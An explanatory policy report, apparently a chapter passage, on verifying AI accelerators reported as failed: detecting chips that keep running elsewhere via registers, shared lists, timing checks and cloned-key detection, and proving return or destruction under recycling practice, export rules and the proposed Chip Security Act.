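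Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips, 1% are removed each year, and 40% of those are replaced. If the verifier closed each old chip's entry when its replacement arrived, it would lose track of 400 old chips a year.

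## Detecting a chip marked failed that runs elsewhere

The operator that says it threw away its tenth chip may be telling the truth, or the chip may be running in another building. Listing it as "missing" in the register won't help anyone find it. Whether anyone detects the chip depends on how it is used next. The table gives four possibilities for such a chip, here called K12 after its device identity key. The checks in the table are illustrative, though several rely on existing products or protocols.

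| What happens | What gives it away | Longest delay | What defeats detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| K12 answers the same verifier | The register lists its key as gone | One check-in interval, or longer if the verifier uses stored status replies | Keeping K12 away from that verifier |
| K12 answers another verifier | Its key is on a shared list or in a shared log | One check-in interval plus the age of the list or log | A verifier that doesn't take part |
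| K12 runs without attesting | Only physical evidence, such as an inspection or a tip | No limit | Keeping K12 out of inspectors' sight |
| Other hardware uses K12's key | Two answers that one chip could not have given | One check-in interval plus the time to compare answers | Using the key in one place at a time |

### K12 answers the same verifier

A technician might find K12 in a cupboard, see that it works and put it in an empty slot. Or the operator might sell it without paperwork to another company that reports to the same regulator. At the next check-in, K12 signs a challenge. The signature is valid, the measurements match the reference values, and the certificate is good unless somebody asked the vendor for a hold. Without a hold, the only sign of a problem is the register entry that marks K12 as failed.

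The verifier therefore has to look up the key of every chip that responds. A program that only checks for the 1,000 expected chips would ignore K12 as an extra.

If the verifier reads the register directly, it will notice K12 within *T* hours of the restart, where *T* is the interval between check-ins. It may take longer if it relies on the certificate's status and stores each status reply for *C* hours. The worst case is a chip that restarts just as its status changes. The stored "good" reply can last another *C* hours, and the next check-in after that can be *T* hours away, so the longest delay is about

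*T + C*

With hourly check-ins and the 24-hour replies in NVIDIA's sample, the maximum delay is 25 hours. With daily check-ins and weekly status updates, it is eight days. If K12 restarts months after its status changed, the stored replies have already expired, so the delay is at most *T*, the time between check-ins.

Many reappearances will be innocent. If a fleet loses 1,000 chips a year and 3% of them reappear without paperwork, the verifier has 30 cases a year to investigate, which seems manageable. If K12 reappears in its old slot, that suggests a clerical error. A clerical error is less likely if K12 appears in another company's building two days after its operator reported it dead.

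Someone who diverts a chip on purpose will keep it away from this verifier, so the check mostly catches mistakes and buyers who don't know where their chips came from.

### K12 answers another verifier

There may be many such buyers. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

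Suppose the last reseller sells K12 to a cloud company abroad. The company's customers want confidential computing, so K12 attests several times a day to a verifier that has no connection with the regulator. That verifier approves K12 because the chip is genuine and its certificate is valid.

The register could close this gap by publishing a shared list of the keys of chips that operators had reported as failed, retired or missing. Other verifiers would download the list every *C* hours and check each chip against it, so the longest delay would again be *T + C*. Somebody at the other verifier would also have to report the match. If the verifier only rejects K12, the new owner learns that the chip is on the list and can stop attesting.

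With a shared log, each verifier records the keys it has seen, and the regulator searches those records for chips that should be out of service. The search can find attestations made before a chip was reported failed. If K12 attested abroad on 1 March and its operator reported it failed at home on 3 March, a search on 4 March would find the 1 March attestation. A status list would miss it because K12 wasn't listed yet. K12's new owner wouldn't find out about the search.

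Operators will object to both arrangements, with some reason. A list of failed chips shows competitors how often an operator's hardware breaks. Totals by model also show which of a vendor's products have a defect, as they would have for Titan's circuit boards. A log of attestations reveals even more, because readers could work out how many chips a cloud company has, how fast its fleet is growing and perhaps who its customers are.

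Publishing a hash of each failed chip's key would let a verifier hash the key of a chip that has just answered and look for a match, without letting outsiders recover the key from the hash. But a customer who rents a chip sees its certificate, so it could collect keys and check later which of its supplier's chips had failed. Private set intersection would expose less, because this cryptographic technique lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest.

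NVIDIA may already receive much of this information, because a status query about K12's device identity certificate probably means that someone has just received a report from K12. If the register shared its list of missing chips with NVIDIA, the company could search for queries about those chips without any verifier publishing anything. It is unclear whether NVIDIA keeps these queries. A verifier that stores replies sends fewer queries, but one a month would be enough to show that a supposedly dead chip works.

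### Blocklists of stolen phones

Mobile networks already run something close to a shared status list. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how it works. Every phone has a unique number, the IMEI, which it transmits when it tries to register with a network. The network checks the number against a blocklist in a Central Equipment Identity Register. If somebody has reported the phone stolen, the network refuses to register it.

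Reliable figures on how much theft phone blocklists prevent are hard to find, so they are weak evidence that a list of missing chips would deter anyone. A thief also can't easily avoid the check on a phone, because a phone is of little use without a network, whereas an accelerator can train a model without ever attesting. On the other hand, thieves can reprogram some phones to send a different IMEI, but a chip that attests has to sign with a secret key.

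A verifier that doesn't use the register's list will accept K12, just as a phone network that doesn't use the blocklist will accept a stolen phone.

### K12 runs without attesting

K12's new owner may have no customers who ask for attestation. The owner can turn off confidential-computing mode, connect K12 to a private network and train models on it. The chip's arithmetic units don't need the device identity key, so K12 works as well as it did before.

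Cryptography can't reveal that K12, a chip marked failed, is running elsewhere, because it only works on messages and K12 no longer sends any. The chip's use could go unnoticed indefinitely.

A regulator could make check-ins compulsory, so that silence would be a breach unless a reason was recorded in the register. IAPS includes chips that have stopped reporting their location among the suspicious cases that regulators could investigate. But K12's operator can explain its silence by saying that the chip is broken, so the regulator would still need to establish whether the reported failure is true.

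Compulsory check-ins are far more effective if the chip needs them to work fully. IAPS describes "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location, and a milder version that limits some of its capabilities, such as the speed of its links to other chips, until the owner resolves the matter. If each check-in authorised a chip to work for one week, K12 could run for at most a week after its last check-in. If the vendor also refused to authorise chips that operators had marked as failed, an operator that falsely reported a failure would lose the use of the chip.

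Requiring chips to renew their authorisation would be a large change to how data centres work. If the vendor's authorisation service went down for longer than a week, legitimate clusters would stop too. A longer authorisation period reduces that risk but lets a diverted chip run for longer. IAPS leaves the engineering of region locks to other work, and a lock would need to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and a strong incentive to remove the lock.

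Location checks also require the chip to respond. Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) that NVIDIA had built an optional feature that would indicate which country a GPU is in. The feature uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions, which an operator can leave off.

A location check can provide a history of the chip's replies from before it went silent. IAPS suggests recording how long each chip normally takes to reply and watching for sudden changes. A chip that replied in 4 milliseconds for a year, then in 9 milliseconds for two days, and was then reported as failed may have been moved before it went silent. It may also have failed normally soon after a change in the data centre's network, so the pattern only justifies a closer look. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing methods give little visibility while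 chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so the history also has gaps.

### CSET's comparison of timing and inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed comparison of ways to locate exported chips. Feldgoise summarised it in the October 2026 interview with Tavenner. It covers physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and what CSET calls ping-based location verification, which relies on reply times.

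CSET assessed whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up on leads. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a similar arrangement, with timing as the first check and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

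Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Twenty miles of fibre adds about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so small delays in software or network equipment can mask the difference. An operator might therefore be able to move a chip across town without noticeably changing its response times.

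Both methods work less well when a chip doesn't respond. A ping to K12 gets no reply, so it produces an alert but no location. An inspector can identify a dead board, but only if it is where the operator says it is. Visiting K12's declared cluster would add no information, because K12 is already known not to be there.

Inspectors' workload depends heavily on how many silent chips have a good explanation. Suppose 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 go silent in a year and the operator has diverted ten of them. If inspectors had to pursue all 1,000, they would investigate 100 chips for every diverted one. If vendors or witnesses had already accounted for 950 of the honest cases, 50 chips would remain, and one in five would be diverted. In this example, signed repair records reduce the workload more than a more precise ping could.

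### How Fleet Intelligence shows a GPU that goes offline

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest widely used system to a compulsory check-in, though NVIDIA presented it in December 2025 as opt-in software. A customer installs a program called an agent on each server, and the agent sends data about the server's GPUs to a service that NVIDIA runs. The agent can only read data, so it cannot lock a GPU that is being used against the rules.

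On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the tool. It said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products when BIS, the US export-control agency, audits them. NVIDIA also said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it will continue to check products at customers' sites. As Voltgrid News points out, the company gave no start date, no list of models and no consequence for operators that refuse.

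Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips are the least likely to have the agent installed.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service mostly tracks whole machines. According to its release notes, the agent sends regular heartbeats to show that it is running, and the service marks the machine as offline when they stop. A "last seen" field gives the time of the latest heartbeat while a machine is online, and the time the service first detected the problem once it is offline. A chart shows the percentage of machines online over the last ten days.

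The customer can have the service automatically remove machines from the main view after they have been offline for a chosen period, though this option is off by default. The service keeps an audit trail of these removals, and the machines still appear in inventory and error reports. K12's retirement may need checking several years later, so a regulator would want that trail to last. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for version 1.1, the service retains data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change the period.

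If only K12 fails in an eight-GPU server, the agent on the host keeps running and the machine stays online. Before version 1.4, one GPU that the driver software couldn't detect could stop a newly enrolled server from reporting its inventory at all. The agent now reports the GPUs it can detect, so this server would presumably show seven. The alert timeline might also show a burst of errors in the "Off the Bus" category, with a recommended action. A regulator could use those errors to confirm that the server had lost contact with K12, but the records would look much the same if a technician had removed a working card.

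The strength of the evidence also depends on the GPU model. Converge Digest reports that the service supports attestation only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, while Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can be monitored but not attested. An H100's reported identity therefore depends on software on a host that the operator controls. Customers can request an inventory report that NVIDIA has digitally signed. The signature protects the report from later editing, but it doesn't show that the data from the host was accurate.

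Fleet Intelligence resembles the inventory software that CSET rejected on security grounds, with attestation added for newer chips. An operator can evade it by not installing the agent on the server where K12 now runs. The new requirement could still make the omission harder to hide, because NVIDIA knows roughly how many GPUs it has sold to each neocloud, at least where it can trace sales through resellers. If a company bought 10,000 GPUs and enrolled 9,800, NVIDIA could ask about the other 200.

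### Other hardware uses K12's key

Someone with physical access to K12 may be able to extract its device identity key and use it in other hardware. A verifier would then accept that hardware's answers as K12's. If K12 is marked "retired" or "destroyed" in the register, the answers trigger the same alarm as K12 itself would. If K12 is back in service, the verifier needs a way to detect that two devices share one key.

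Reply times can show that two devices hold the same key. Suppose servers in Frankfurt and Singapore both challenge K12 within the same minute, and each gets an answer in under 10 milliseconds. Each answer must have come from a device within 1,000 kilometres of the server that received it. The cities are about 10,000 kilometres apart, so two different devices must have answered. Slow answers are much weaker evidence, because one chip can answer both challenges over long connections.

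This is straightforward when one verifier sees every answer. Engineers of sensor networks, which consist of many cheap wireless devices, had to solve the problem without one. Parno, Perrig and Gligor (2005), in *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks*, propose that the devices act as witnesses for one another:

1. Each device signs a statement of its identity and location and sends it to its neighbours.
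2. Some of the neighbours forward the statement to randomly chosen devices elsewhere in the network, which store it.
3. If a witness receives two statements with the same identity and different locations, it has proof of a copy.
4. The witness sends both statements to the whole network, and the other devices stop dealing with that identity.

The random choice matters because an attacker who knew the witnesses in advance could capture them first.

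For accelerators, the witnesses could be separate verifiers. Suppose there are *n* of them, and each report goes to *w* chosen at random. A witness chosen for the second report has a probability of 1 − *w*/*n* of not having received the first. The probability that all *w* of them missed it is about (1 − *w*/*n*)ʷ, or roughly exp(−*w*²/*n*). So the two reports share at least one witness with a probability of about

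*1 − exp(−w²/n)*

With 100 verifiers and 10 witnesses per report, the chance that two reports about the same chip share at least one witness is 63%. With 20 witnesses per report, it is 98%. The number of witnesses needs to grow only with the square root of the number of verifiers, so a network of 10,000 verifiers would need 200 witnesses per report for the same 98% chance.

Repeated check-ins also make detection more likely. If both devices report every hour and each report gets a fresh set of 10 witnesses, the chance of missing the copy five rounds in a row is about exp(−5), or 0.7%. Detection is less likely if some witnesses don't report duplicates. If half of the 100 verifiers don't, using 20 witnesses per report gives about an 86% chance of detecting the copy in each round.

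Using random witnesses also exposes less commercial information than a shared log does. If each report goes to 10 of 100 verifiers, each verifier holds only about a tenth of the reports. But verifiers would have to store reports about chips they don't otherwise deal with, and somebody would have to pay them for it.

Duplicate serial numbers don't always indicate fraud. NVIDIA's release notes list a bug, since fixed, that made Fleet Intelligence report duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. A regulator that treated every duplicate as fraud would have accused honest customers. Two valid signatures from the same device identity key are much harder to attribute to a reporting error.

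An operator cheating carefully would use K12's key in only one place at a time. The operator could leave a cheap device in the cluster to answer as K12 and move the real chip elsewhere, where it would never attest. The verifier would receive answers signed with one key, on schedule and from the right place, so the operator wouldn't even have to report a failure. A test that requires a large amount of arithmetic within a time limit could expose a substitute with much less computing power than K12.

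Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognising a chip by its physical characteristics rather than a stored key. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. But if the method wrongly rejected a genuine chip in one of every 1,000 checks, hourly checks on a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 2,400 false alarms a day. A repair might also change a chip's fingerprint, in which case the verifier would have to take a new one when readmitting the chip.

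### Objections to tracking chips

Critics have mostly objected to location tracking in general, especially since members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of it for exported chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible".

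That objection is weaker now for chips that respond. IAPS estimated that a software-only timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays the recollection of Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that NVIDIA's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing and NVIDIA didn't comment, so the 100,000 GPUs already in Fleet Intelligence are better evidence, at least that monitoring works at this scale.

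Hoefer also argues that a chip's location means little by itself. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company, or a firm with ties to China might be renting it. CSET accepts this limit, according to Voltgrid News, since a ping doesn't reveal who is using a chip. The limit matters less for K12. Its operator has reported that it failed, so any evidence that it is running contradicts the report, whoever the user is.

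He claims that owners can reroute or disable pings, and disabling them does work. But rerouting a ping through another server adds time, so it can't make a distant chip look closer than it is. IAPS does warn that an adversary could use dark fibre, which is spare cable without the usual congestion and detours. The signal would then arrive sooner than expected, which would mislead a verifier that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one that uses only the speed-of-light limit. Disabling the ping is the obvious choice for someone with a chip that is officially broken.

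Another worry is that a tracking system would be a target for hackers and reveal where sensitive clusters are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a decent answer to fears of government surveillance, but it doesn't address hacking, since one company's map of its customers' clusters might be a very attractive target.

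Honest companies would bear much of the burden, since smugglers won't complete the paperwork. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin calls the new US export rules "another hurdle" for customers who have already passed screening, but says his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Operators with a lot of failing hardware would have even more to do, because each chip that stops reporting could prompt questions.

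Some data centres have no outside connection, for security reasons, so their chips cannot answer a remote verifier. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits for these sites. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, and that an operator with warning can move chips out before the auditors arrive. An auditor who arrived unannounced could connect a portable verifier to the internal network, challenge every chip and compare the keys with the register. If K12 had ended up there, its key would match the missing entry. Detection could take as long as the time between visits.

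## Proving that a chip was returned or destroyed

K12's operator may have honestly believed the chip was dead when throwing it away. But someone else may have repaired it, and K12 could still be running today.

In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China repair advanced NVIDIA chips (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, carried by BNN Bloomberg). Two of them, both in Shenzhen, said they mostly fix H100s, which US authorities barred from sale in China in 2022. One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and tests its repairs in a room that holds 256 servers, under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The other can repair up to 200 a month. At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year, as many as a fleet of 840,000 would lose at an annual removal rate of 1%.

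These numbers should be treated with some caution, because both companies described their own business anonymously and the story gives no success rate. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support is "a nonstarter", but NVIDIA has an obvious interest in saying so, and customers who keep paying for repairs presumably get working chips back. The figures also predate the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed how the agency reviews applications to export some advanced chips, so demand may have shifted since.

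The first company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU (about $1,400 to $2,800), and the second charges about 10% of the GPU's original price. Traders said that a server with eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA model, cost more than 3 million yuan in China, or about 375,000 yuan per GPU if the rest of the server is ignored. If a working chip sells for *P*, a repair attempt costs *c*, and a fraction *s* of attempts succeed, a repairer can pay up to

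*sP − c*

for a dead chip. If half of all attempts succeed (a guess) and each costs 10% of the price, a dead B200 is worth up to 150,000 yuan, or about $21,000. Even a chip that nobody can fix may be worth something for parts. Anyone who handles dead accelerators can therefore make money by sending them to a repairer instead of a shredder.

### Five kinds of proof

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the ways to prove that an AI accelerator was returned or destroyed, so the one below is an illustration.

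| Proof | Who could lie | What would expose the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's statement | The operator | The chip attests again, or an inspector asks to see it |
| Vendor's receipt | The operator, by sending a different board under the chip's label; the vendor, by signing for a chip it never received | The chip's signature on the vendor's test bench; an audit of the vendor's stock |
| Recycler's certificate | The recycler or its staff, by selling the chip | A surprise visit, or the chip turning up in use |
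| Witnessed shredding | The operator, by swapping in another chip; the witness, for a bribe | An identity check just before shredding; a second witness |
| Dead chip kept in storage | The operator, by swapping the chip or repairing it later | Seals and repeat visits |

An operator can easily say that a chip was returned or destroyed, and a false statement may go unnoticed until the chip turns up. Photographs help only slightly. A picture of a drilled board with B12's label on it doesn't prove that the board is B12 (K12's board).

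### Vendor receipts work best under warranty

A vendor's receipt is better evidence, partly because the vendor has a financial reason to check what it receives. According to sources in the BNN Bloomberg story, NVIDIA usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty. If an operator sent in a junk board under K12's label, NVIDIA would be giving away a new accelerator. NVIDIA is also better equipped than anyone else to get K12 to power on and sign a challenge, and it may have factory records to use if that fails.

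The incentive to check weakens when the warranty runs out, normally after three years. The same sources said that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which means many chips will first fail when the vendor no longer has to replace them. Their operators may turn to an independent repairer or a scrap dealer, whose receipts would be weaker evidence of what happened to the chip.

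An auditor can check what a vendor did with the chips by counting the vendor's stock. If the vendor signed for 400 chips in a year, sent 250 repaired ones to registered operators and has destruction certificates for 120, the auditor should find 30 at the depot. If the auditor finds only 22, eight chips either left without a record or never arrived.

### How a recycler took Titan apart

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility shut down its Titan supercomputer in August 2019. According to an article from the facility, eight employees of Cray, Titan's manufacturer, spent 23 days moving 430,000 pounds of components and related equipment out of the building. Fifteen lorries took the load nearly 1,000 miles to a Dallas plant owned by Regency Technologies, a recycler certified under the Responsible Recycling (R2) standard.

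Regency's workers took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the pieces by material. Machines then shredded the circuit boards, processors and GPUs to isolate their precious metals, and refiners bought the gold and platinum.

Recyclers had little reason to cheat. Craig Webb, who oversaw Cray's recycling programme, said the GPUs' custom packaging made them hard to resell and that separating them from their assemblies would have cost too much in labour. A recycler with a pallet of H100s would be much more tempted to resell them.

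Even so, not all of Titan's GPUs were shredded. Webb mentions that Cray sent some to another supercomputer as spares. That was reasonable, but a single certificate of destruction for the whole machine would have been wrong about those GPUs.

The article reports Titan's remains in pounds, pallets and lorries, which suits a recycling project but is far too coarse for tracking chips. If each GPU module weighed two pounds, 100 missing modules would reduce the total weight by 200 pounds, less than 0.05%. A regulator would want someone to record each board's serial number at the shredder and compare it with a list of the boards in the machine on its last day. Oak Ridge's inventory runs could have supplied that list.

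The recycler's certification doesn't help much here either. The nonprofit that established R2's practices promotes "responsible reuse, repair, and recycling", so a certified company that repairs a dead GPU and sells it may be doing what the standard encourages.

### Why a wiped chip still works

Disposal companies also issue certificates of data sanitisation. The main American guidance is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reached its second revision in September 2025 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). It defines sanitisation as a process that makes it infeasible, for a given level of effort, to access the data on a storage medium, so a sanitised device may still work perfectly.

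*What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?*, a page from BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, explains that "purge" methods remove the data but can leave the medium fit for reuse, so they suit equipment that an organisation plans to sell or return. "Destroy" methods, such as shredding and melting, rule out reuse. If a recycler certifies that it purged K12's server, the server probably still works.

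Wiping matters even less for an accelerator than for a disk drive. A GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so an unplugged chip holds very little customer data, and the next owner can run programs on the chip without that data. A wipe that also erased the chip's secret keys could leave a regulator worse off, because the chip could still compute but could no longer attest.

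The guidance is more useful as a model for paperwork. Phonecheck, which sells software for testing used devices, lists fields that NIST recommends for a certificate of sanitisation, including the manufacturer, model and serial number, any property number the organisation assigned, and the type and source of the medium. Phonecheck adds that a good certificate names the method, the technique and the current standard.

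Those fields suit a disk drive, where the serial number and the data normally stay together. With an accelerator, a repairer can remove the chip before the numbered board is shredded. A recycler could then truthfully certify that it had destroyed board B12 while chip K12 ran on a new board elsewhere. A server contains both drives and GPUs, so a recycler could also shred the drives, issue a valid certificate for them and sell the GPUs.

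A destruction record for accelerators would therefore need a few more fields, such as:

- the device identity key that the register pairs with the board's serial number;
- whether the processor package was still on the board;
- whether the chip could power on, and the challenge it signed if so;
- the date, the place, and the names of the machine's operator and any witness;
- where the fragments went.

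No standard seems to require this combination. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists traceability throughout the semiconductor life cycle as one of five priority areas that participants identified in January 2026. Work on traceability might eventually lead to a form that recyclers can fill in.

### Shredding a dead chip or keeping it

A witness can confirm that the chip and the board go into the shredder together. The witness reads the label, looks up the paired key, challenges the chip if it powers on, checks that the processor package is in place and watches until the board is in pieces. Recyclers may object to outsiders on the shredding floor. Regency's processes, for example, are confidential and proprietary, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility article. An operator could avoid this problem by bringing a mobile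 shredder to the data centre, and the witness would then not need to follow a lorry to the recycler.

The procedure is weakest for a chip that won't power on, because the witness can check only its labels and markings. An operator who wanted to keep K12 could stick its label on a similar board that really was dead, and shredding that board would destroy the evidence of the swap.

The best reason to keep dead chips for a while is that a second inspector can re-examine a stored board or try it on a different test bench. If it powers on and signs with another chip's key, the inspector has caught a swap. If it signs with K12's key and passes a function test, the inspector has found a working chip that the operator reported as failed.

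But a stored chip could be repaired and used again. The Shenzhen repairers make their living by fixing boards that others considered dead, and a determined operator could hire people with similar skills. A storeroom therefore needs seals and repeat visits for as long as it holds any chips. Stored chips also accumulate, so a fleet that permanently loses 400 a year would have 2,000 in storage after five years.

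Combining the two methods seems better than relying on either alone. The operator could keep dead chips under seal until a quarterly visit, when inspectors would test some and then watch all of them being shredded. With 400 losses a year, the storeroom would hold about 100 chips at most.

### What Licence Exception RPL requires

US export law already covers what happens to some replaced parts, though it requires little proof. Licence Exception RPL covers repairs, letting a company ship controlled goods without applying for a licence each time. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* gives the text as it stood in August 2026.

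RPL allows exporters to replace defective parts one for one. Its definition of parts includes "printed circuit boards with components mounted thereon", so an accelerator module probably qualifies. The original equipment must have been exported lawfully, which excludes the smuggled H100s in Shenzhen. The new part must not improve the equipment's performance, so a vendor couldn't use RPL to replace an H100 with a B200. Exporters can't use RPL to build up a stock of spares abroad, but they can replenish an authorised stock as the owner uses it.

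These conditions would help a verifier because they tie each new part to one old part. The old part must either be returned promptly to the supplier of the replacement (or to a foreign firm that the supplier controls) or be destroyed abroad. But the text doesn't define "promptly" or require a witness to the destruction. The rules for many destinations are a bit firmer when an exporter replaces a whole unit as defective. The exporter must destroy or return the old unit, either before the new one leaves the United States or promptly afterwards.

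Keeping dead chips in a storeroom could conflict with RPL. An operator that received K9 under RPL and kept K3 for a quarterly inspection might not be returning K3 promptly. BIS could accept a sealed, inspected store as a temporary alternative, but the August text doesn't include that option.

RPL does require proof for military items in the "600 series" and for equipment and software that detect explosives or concealed objects. Exporters of these goods must keep a certification that the old item was destroyed or returned, a record of its location, and the names and addresses of those who received items for replacement, repair or service. AI chips fall under other control numbers, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An exporter who replaces an H100 under RPL therefore doesn't have to keep that certification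 under this requirement, though general recordkeeping rules still apply.

The rules for firearms are stricter still. When certain firearms enter the United States temporarily for servicing, the importer has to give customs a list of each one's make, model and serial number, and the firearms can't stay longer than a year. BIS could apply both rules to AI chips and add each chip's device identity key to the list.

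It is unclear whether RPL is available for every AI chip and destination. A separate section of the regulations restricts the use of licence exceptions, and BIS amended that part of the regulations in November 2026. RPL also doesn't cover ordinary retirement, so an operator who scraps a chip without requesting a replacement has no duty under RPL to account for it.

### The Commerce rule of November 2026

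The Bureau of Industry and Security's newest rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

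It is unclear whether the rule requires inventories or disposal records. Its summary mentions checks on customers and reports on exempt transactions, but not inventories or proof of destruction. However, the rule also amends Part 762 of the export regulations, which covers recordkeeping, so any new requirement to keep such records could be there.

The reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter. If the reports cover only shipments, BIS will learn which chips arrived but not which ones later broke.

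The rule may still affect how operators dispose of chips, because its licence requirement applies to transfers within the five countries as well as exports to them. A Malaysian operator may therefore need a licence to sell a retired GPU to another Malaysian company. It is less clear whether the operator would need one to sell a dead GPU to a scrap dealer.

Some operators may also have a new reason to invent failures. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre requirement applies above 12,000,000 in total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 H100s. A data centre that uses 800 H100s to serve Chinese companies could appear to be under the threshold by reporting 100 of them dead, if BIS counts only working chips. A rule like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which counts dead chips until someone certifies their destruction, would remove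 this incentive.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, still a bill, could make physical inventories a legal requirement. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". One of about four options for this mechanism is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. As Rehman notes, the Commerce Department would choose among the options, so inventories might never become compulsory. Rehman wrote on 18 November that Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and that the final text was due in December.

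Auditors checking an inventory need disposal records to account for missing chips. If a company imported 1,000 chips and auditors find 960, the company has to explain the other 40. If it has vendor receipts for 25 and certificates of witnessed destruction for 12, three are left to investigate. Without any receipts or certificates, the auditors couldn't tell whether the 40 chips had failed or been smuggled.

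The committee's text would also require exporters or other responsible parties to notify BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted a chip, though they would have reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. If Commerce chose location checks, each dead chip could trigger a report once that time ran out, even if it was in a vendor's depot. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to write the detailed rule, in which it could specify which receipts or certificates would prove that a chip was returned or destroyed.

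Section 6(c) would let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it. The record would be close to a national register of exported chips, but it would not include whether each chip works.

Commerce would have a year to require the basic mechanisms. It would have two years to assess stronger ones, then up to two more to require them. A chip that fails in 2027 might reach a scrapyard before any of these requirements take effect.

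### What stronger proof costs

Witnesses are cheap if operators can wait for periodic visits. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips permanently loses 400 a year and each visit costs $5,000. A separate visit for each lost chip would cost $2 million a year, while quarterly visits would cost $20,000 a year, or $50 per lost chip. If the fleet occupied ten buildings that each needed quarterly visits, the cost would be $500 per lost chip, or about 1% of what a B200 cost in China in 2025.

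If a repairer would pay $21,000 for a dead B200, shredding 400 of them would destroy up to $8.4 million of value. That price comes from a market with little legal supply, and a lawful refurbisher would probably pay much less, but the loss could still easily exceed the inspectors' fees. A regulator therefore shouldn't insist on destruction when a verified transfer would be enough. A registered repairer could sign for the chip just as a vendor does, and the chip would go through readmission once it worked again.

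For chips under warranty, a vendor's receipt with occasional stock audits is probably enough. This adds little cost, and the vendor has examined the chip with its own money at stake. Witnessed shredding makes more sense for out-of-warranty chips that no registered repairer wants.

Confidentiality may rule out returning the chip to the vendor, which is the cheapest option. An operator of a classified system might not let any hardware leave the building, so the witness would have to come inside. Commercial operators are more likely to worry that a regular visitor will learn how often their chips fail. The witness could reduce this exposure by sending the register only the keys of the destroyed chips, without the site or the type of fault. Vendors may object to inspectors opening a stored chip to study its design. A test bench that powers the chip on and challenges its key would reveal much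 less, but it wouldn't work on a completely dead chip.

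## Testing whether reported failures are plausible

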